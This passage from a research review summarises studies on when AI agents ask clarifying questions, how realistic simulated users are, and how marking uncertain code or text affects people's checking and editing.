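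Tang and colleagues judge an agent's questions by its first plan, because the final plans make agents look better at asking than they are. An agent could revise a plan up to twice after the operator rejected it, and the rejection itself was a clue. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet 40% of its plans went from unworkable to workable after revision.

The benchmark is stricter than most workplaces in that operators answer only questions about a specific object. An agent that asks whether there are any other constraints learns nothing, though a real dispatcher would probably mention the broken truck. This rule helps test whether an agent can work out what matters, but agents would probably fail less often with a helpful colleague.

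### Asking when no answer is needed

Other tests detect when agents ask too many questions. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact rule for when a question is necessary. Suppose a group is choosing an apartment and one member has not ranked two of the options. If the same apartment is best however that member ranks them, the agent should act. If the choice depends on the ranking, it should ask. If no apartment meets both the budget and the commuting limit, knowing more about preferences won't help, so the agent should propose relaxing a constraint, using the least burdensome change that the group allows.

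The benchmark contains 4,320 tasks in pairs. Both tasks in a pair have the same source of uncertainty, but only one requires the agent to ask or relax a constraint. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of tasks and got both tasks right in 85.6% of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were in tasks where it should simply have acted. Claude 5 Sonnet made 551 errors, 468 of them in tasks of this kind.

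Agents may be asking about the gaps they can see and overlooking the rest, without checking in either case whether the answer would change what they do. This could explain why these results seem to contradict Ask2Decide, where agents learned too little before planning. In the apartment task, the agent can see which ranking is missing and only has to decide whether it matters, but nothing in the Ask2Decide request points to the broken truck.

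The tendency to ask needlessly also depends on the prompt. In a separate set of 540 pairs, GPT-6 Astra got both halves right 76.7% of the time. When the researchers spelled out what each kind of response had to contain, its score rose to 98.3% on the same tasks. Claude 5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro also improved. A designer should therefore try clearer instructions before concluding that a model can't tell when to ask.

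### Simulated users and real ones

Testing an agent with people is slow, so researchers often have a language model play the user. To see how realistic these simulated users are, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, covering 22 of the tasks. People wrote shorter replies than a language model with a simple prompt, with an average of 24 characters compared with 35. The largest difference came after the agent proposed a wrong plan. In 43% of these replies, people rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. The simulated operator left out the fact 7% of the time.

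Testing with a simulated operator makes recovery from unworkable plans look too easy. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent, 48.5% of first plans were unworkable with the simulated operator and 32.9% with people. After revisions, these shares fell to 6.1% with the simulated operator and 7.6% with people, although the difference between the two is small.

Tang and colleagues then built a more realistic operator, CalOp. Before each reply, it randomly picks a type of behaviour, such as rejecting a plan without explanation, at the rate they had observed in people. It left out the correcting fact 48% of the time, and on 11 measures of how people reply, it differed from people about half as much, on average, as the simple version did. The main results barely changed with the operator. With either one, many of the agent's first plans were unworkable when it had to ask, but few were when it had all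 the facts.

The people in this study stood in for dispatchers and nurses. They read the facts from notes and could see on the screen whether a plan was right. An expert with a stake in the outcome might explain more, or might be too busy to answer.

A simulated user that is too helpful can also spoil training. Deng and colleagues found that if it reveals the goal in response to any question, the agent learns to ask vague questions. Their simulated user gives information only when a question is specific and relevant. *JumpStarter* (2024), a language-model system for planning tasks, bases its simulated user's behavior on 16 logged sessions, in which people saved about 75% of the system's drafts. An uncalibrated simulated user might have accepted them all.

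### Feeling understood and checking less

Even a simulated user that writes like a person can't show whether answering an assistant's questions makes people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 180 people. They note that commercial assistants increasingly ask questions before they answer, citing product documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Each person worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Every decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and a matter of taste. The lock, for instance, had to be installed within a week, but people could install it themselves or have someone else do it. Half the participants first answered two questions about their tastes, and the assistant followed their answers. For the other half, it picked the options at random. Two of the three recommendations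 each broke one requirement. For example, someone who chose to install the lock themselves might get a suitable lock that took two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty recommendations in which people named the error | 38% | 30% |
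| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in naming errors. People who answered questions also felt the assistant understood their needs better, but their general trust in it did not change.

Participants were more likely to miss an error in a part of the recommendation that the assistant had asked them about. They accepted 60% of recommendations with an error in such a part and named the error in 23% of cases, compared with 43% and 37% when the error was elsewhere. They may have felt that a part was settled once they had answered a question about it, such as how they wanted to install the lock.

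Accepting more is partly reasonable, because the questions led to recommendations that suited people better. People asked for changes because of taste in 11% of cases, compared with 19% without questions. Some people in the group without questions may have rejected a faulty recommendation because they disliked the option, without noticing the error. The comparison between parts has the same problem, since only the parts with questions followed the person's taste. The study therefore can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal answer. A real assistant normally asks questions and personalizes its answers, so the risk remains whichever causes it.

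Participants also had nothing to lose from a bad choice, so they might check a real lease more carefully. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants show which requirements they have checked, and run extra checks on the parts they asked about. The second suggestion seems especially useful because it doesn't depend on the person paying attention.

### Marking doubtful code

Instead of asking, an agent can mark the parts of its answer that it is unsure about. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word). A low probability often means only that there were several good ways to continue, so the obvious method of highlighting improbable tokens can flag wording that is fine. For example, a programmer could call a variable "total", "sum" or "result", so each name has a fairly low probability even though all three would work.

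Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared marking low-probability tokens with marking the code that a programmer would probably change. To predict those changes, they had nine programmers correct code written by the language model Codex, six per task, and marked every token that at least four of the six had changed. In one task, the code converted numbers to base 7 but added an extra zero. The method based on programmers' changes marked only the zero, while the one based on probability marked ordinary words such as "if", "else" and "return", which were correct.

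Thirty other programmers then corrected three pieces of code, one with each kind of marking and one with none. They had ten minutes for each. The two methods marked about the same amount of code in total.

| | No marks | Improbable code | Code likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests the code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
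| Marked tokens that people changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Usefulness of the marks (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

When the likely edits were marked, people worked significantly faster than when the improbable code was marked, and they added significantly less code than when nothing was marked. The differences in tests passed were not significant, so the study doesn't establish that either kind of marking leads to better code.

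The marks did direct people's attention. Programmers changed 47% of the tokens that the second method would have highlighted when they saw no marks, and 65% when they saw the marks. For improbable tokens, the share was 23% without marks and 26% with them. People seem to have ignored marks that did not point to plausible mistakes. The marks were closely tied to what the programmers were trying to achieve, unlike the uncertainty bar that the Tetris trainers could shrink by pressing either button.

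The comparison favoured the likely edits because the researchers had watched other people fix the same code. An everyday tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training it on records of programmers' past edits. Participants also wanted to know why the tool had marked a piece of code, since they could not tell from a highlight alone whether to delete it or add to it.

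### Marking doubtful text

Someone reading a medical answer has to check it against other sources, whereas a programmer can test code by running it. A display of uncertainty may affect whether the reader checks. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people each judge eight medical questions with the help of a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no display of uncertainty. The second saw improbable words shaded red, the third saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, and the fourth saw one score for the whole answer. Participants could also follow links or search the web.

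None of the displays significantly changed how often people were right. With shaded words, people agreed with the language model in 73% of cases, up from 67% without any display. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% when the model was right, but also from 52% to 57% when it was wrong. Since half the answers were wrong, the gains and losses cancelled out.

The diagram reduced outside checking but did not increase agreement. With the diagram, people clicked on links for 32% of the questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% without a display. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram seemed clear enough for people to judge the answer from it alone. Relying on it that way would be a poor substitute for checking, because the model supplied both the scores and the answer.

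Each display also used a different presentation, and the word display relied on word probabilities, while the other two relied on the model's own statements of confidence. The study therefore can't isolate the effect of marking smaller or larger parts of an answer. The language model, GPT-4o mini, was also much weaker than the models of 2026, and better uncertainty scores might have helped people more.

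*SpanUQ* (2026), a method for scoring individual passages, also warns that if only a few passages in an answer are highlighted, readers may assume that someone has checked the rest. Methods that look for disagreement between repeated answers are weakest when the model makes the same false claim every time, because the claim then looks certain. *SpanUQ* recommends telling readers that low uncertainty does not mean a statement is correct, and avoiding designs that make unmarked text look verified.
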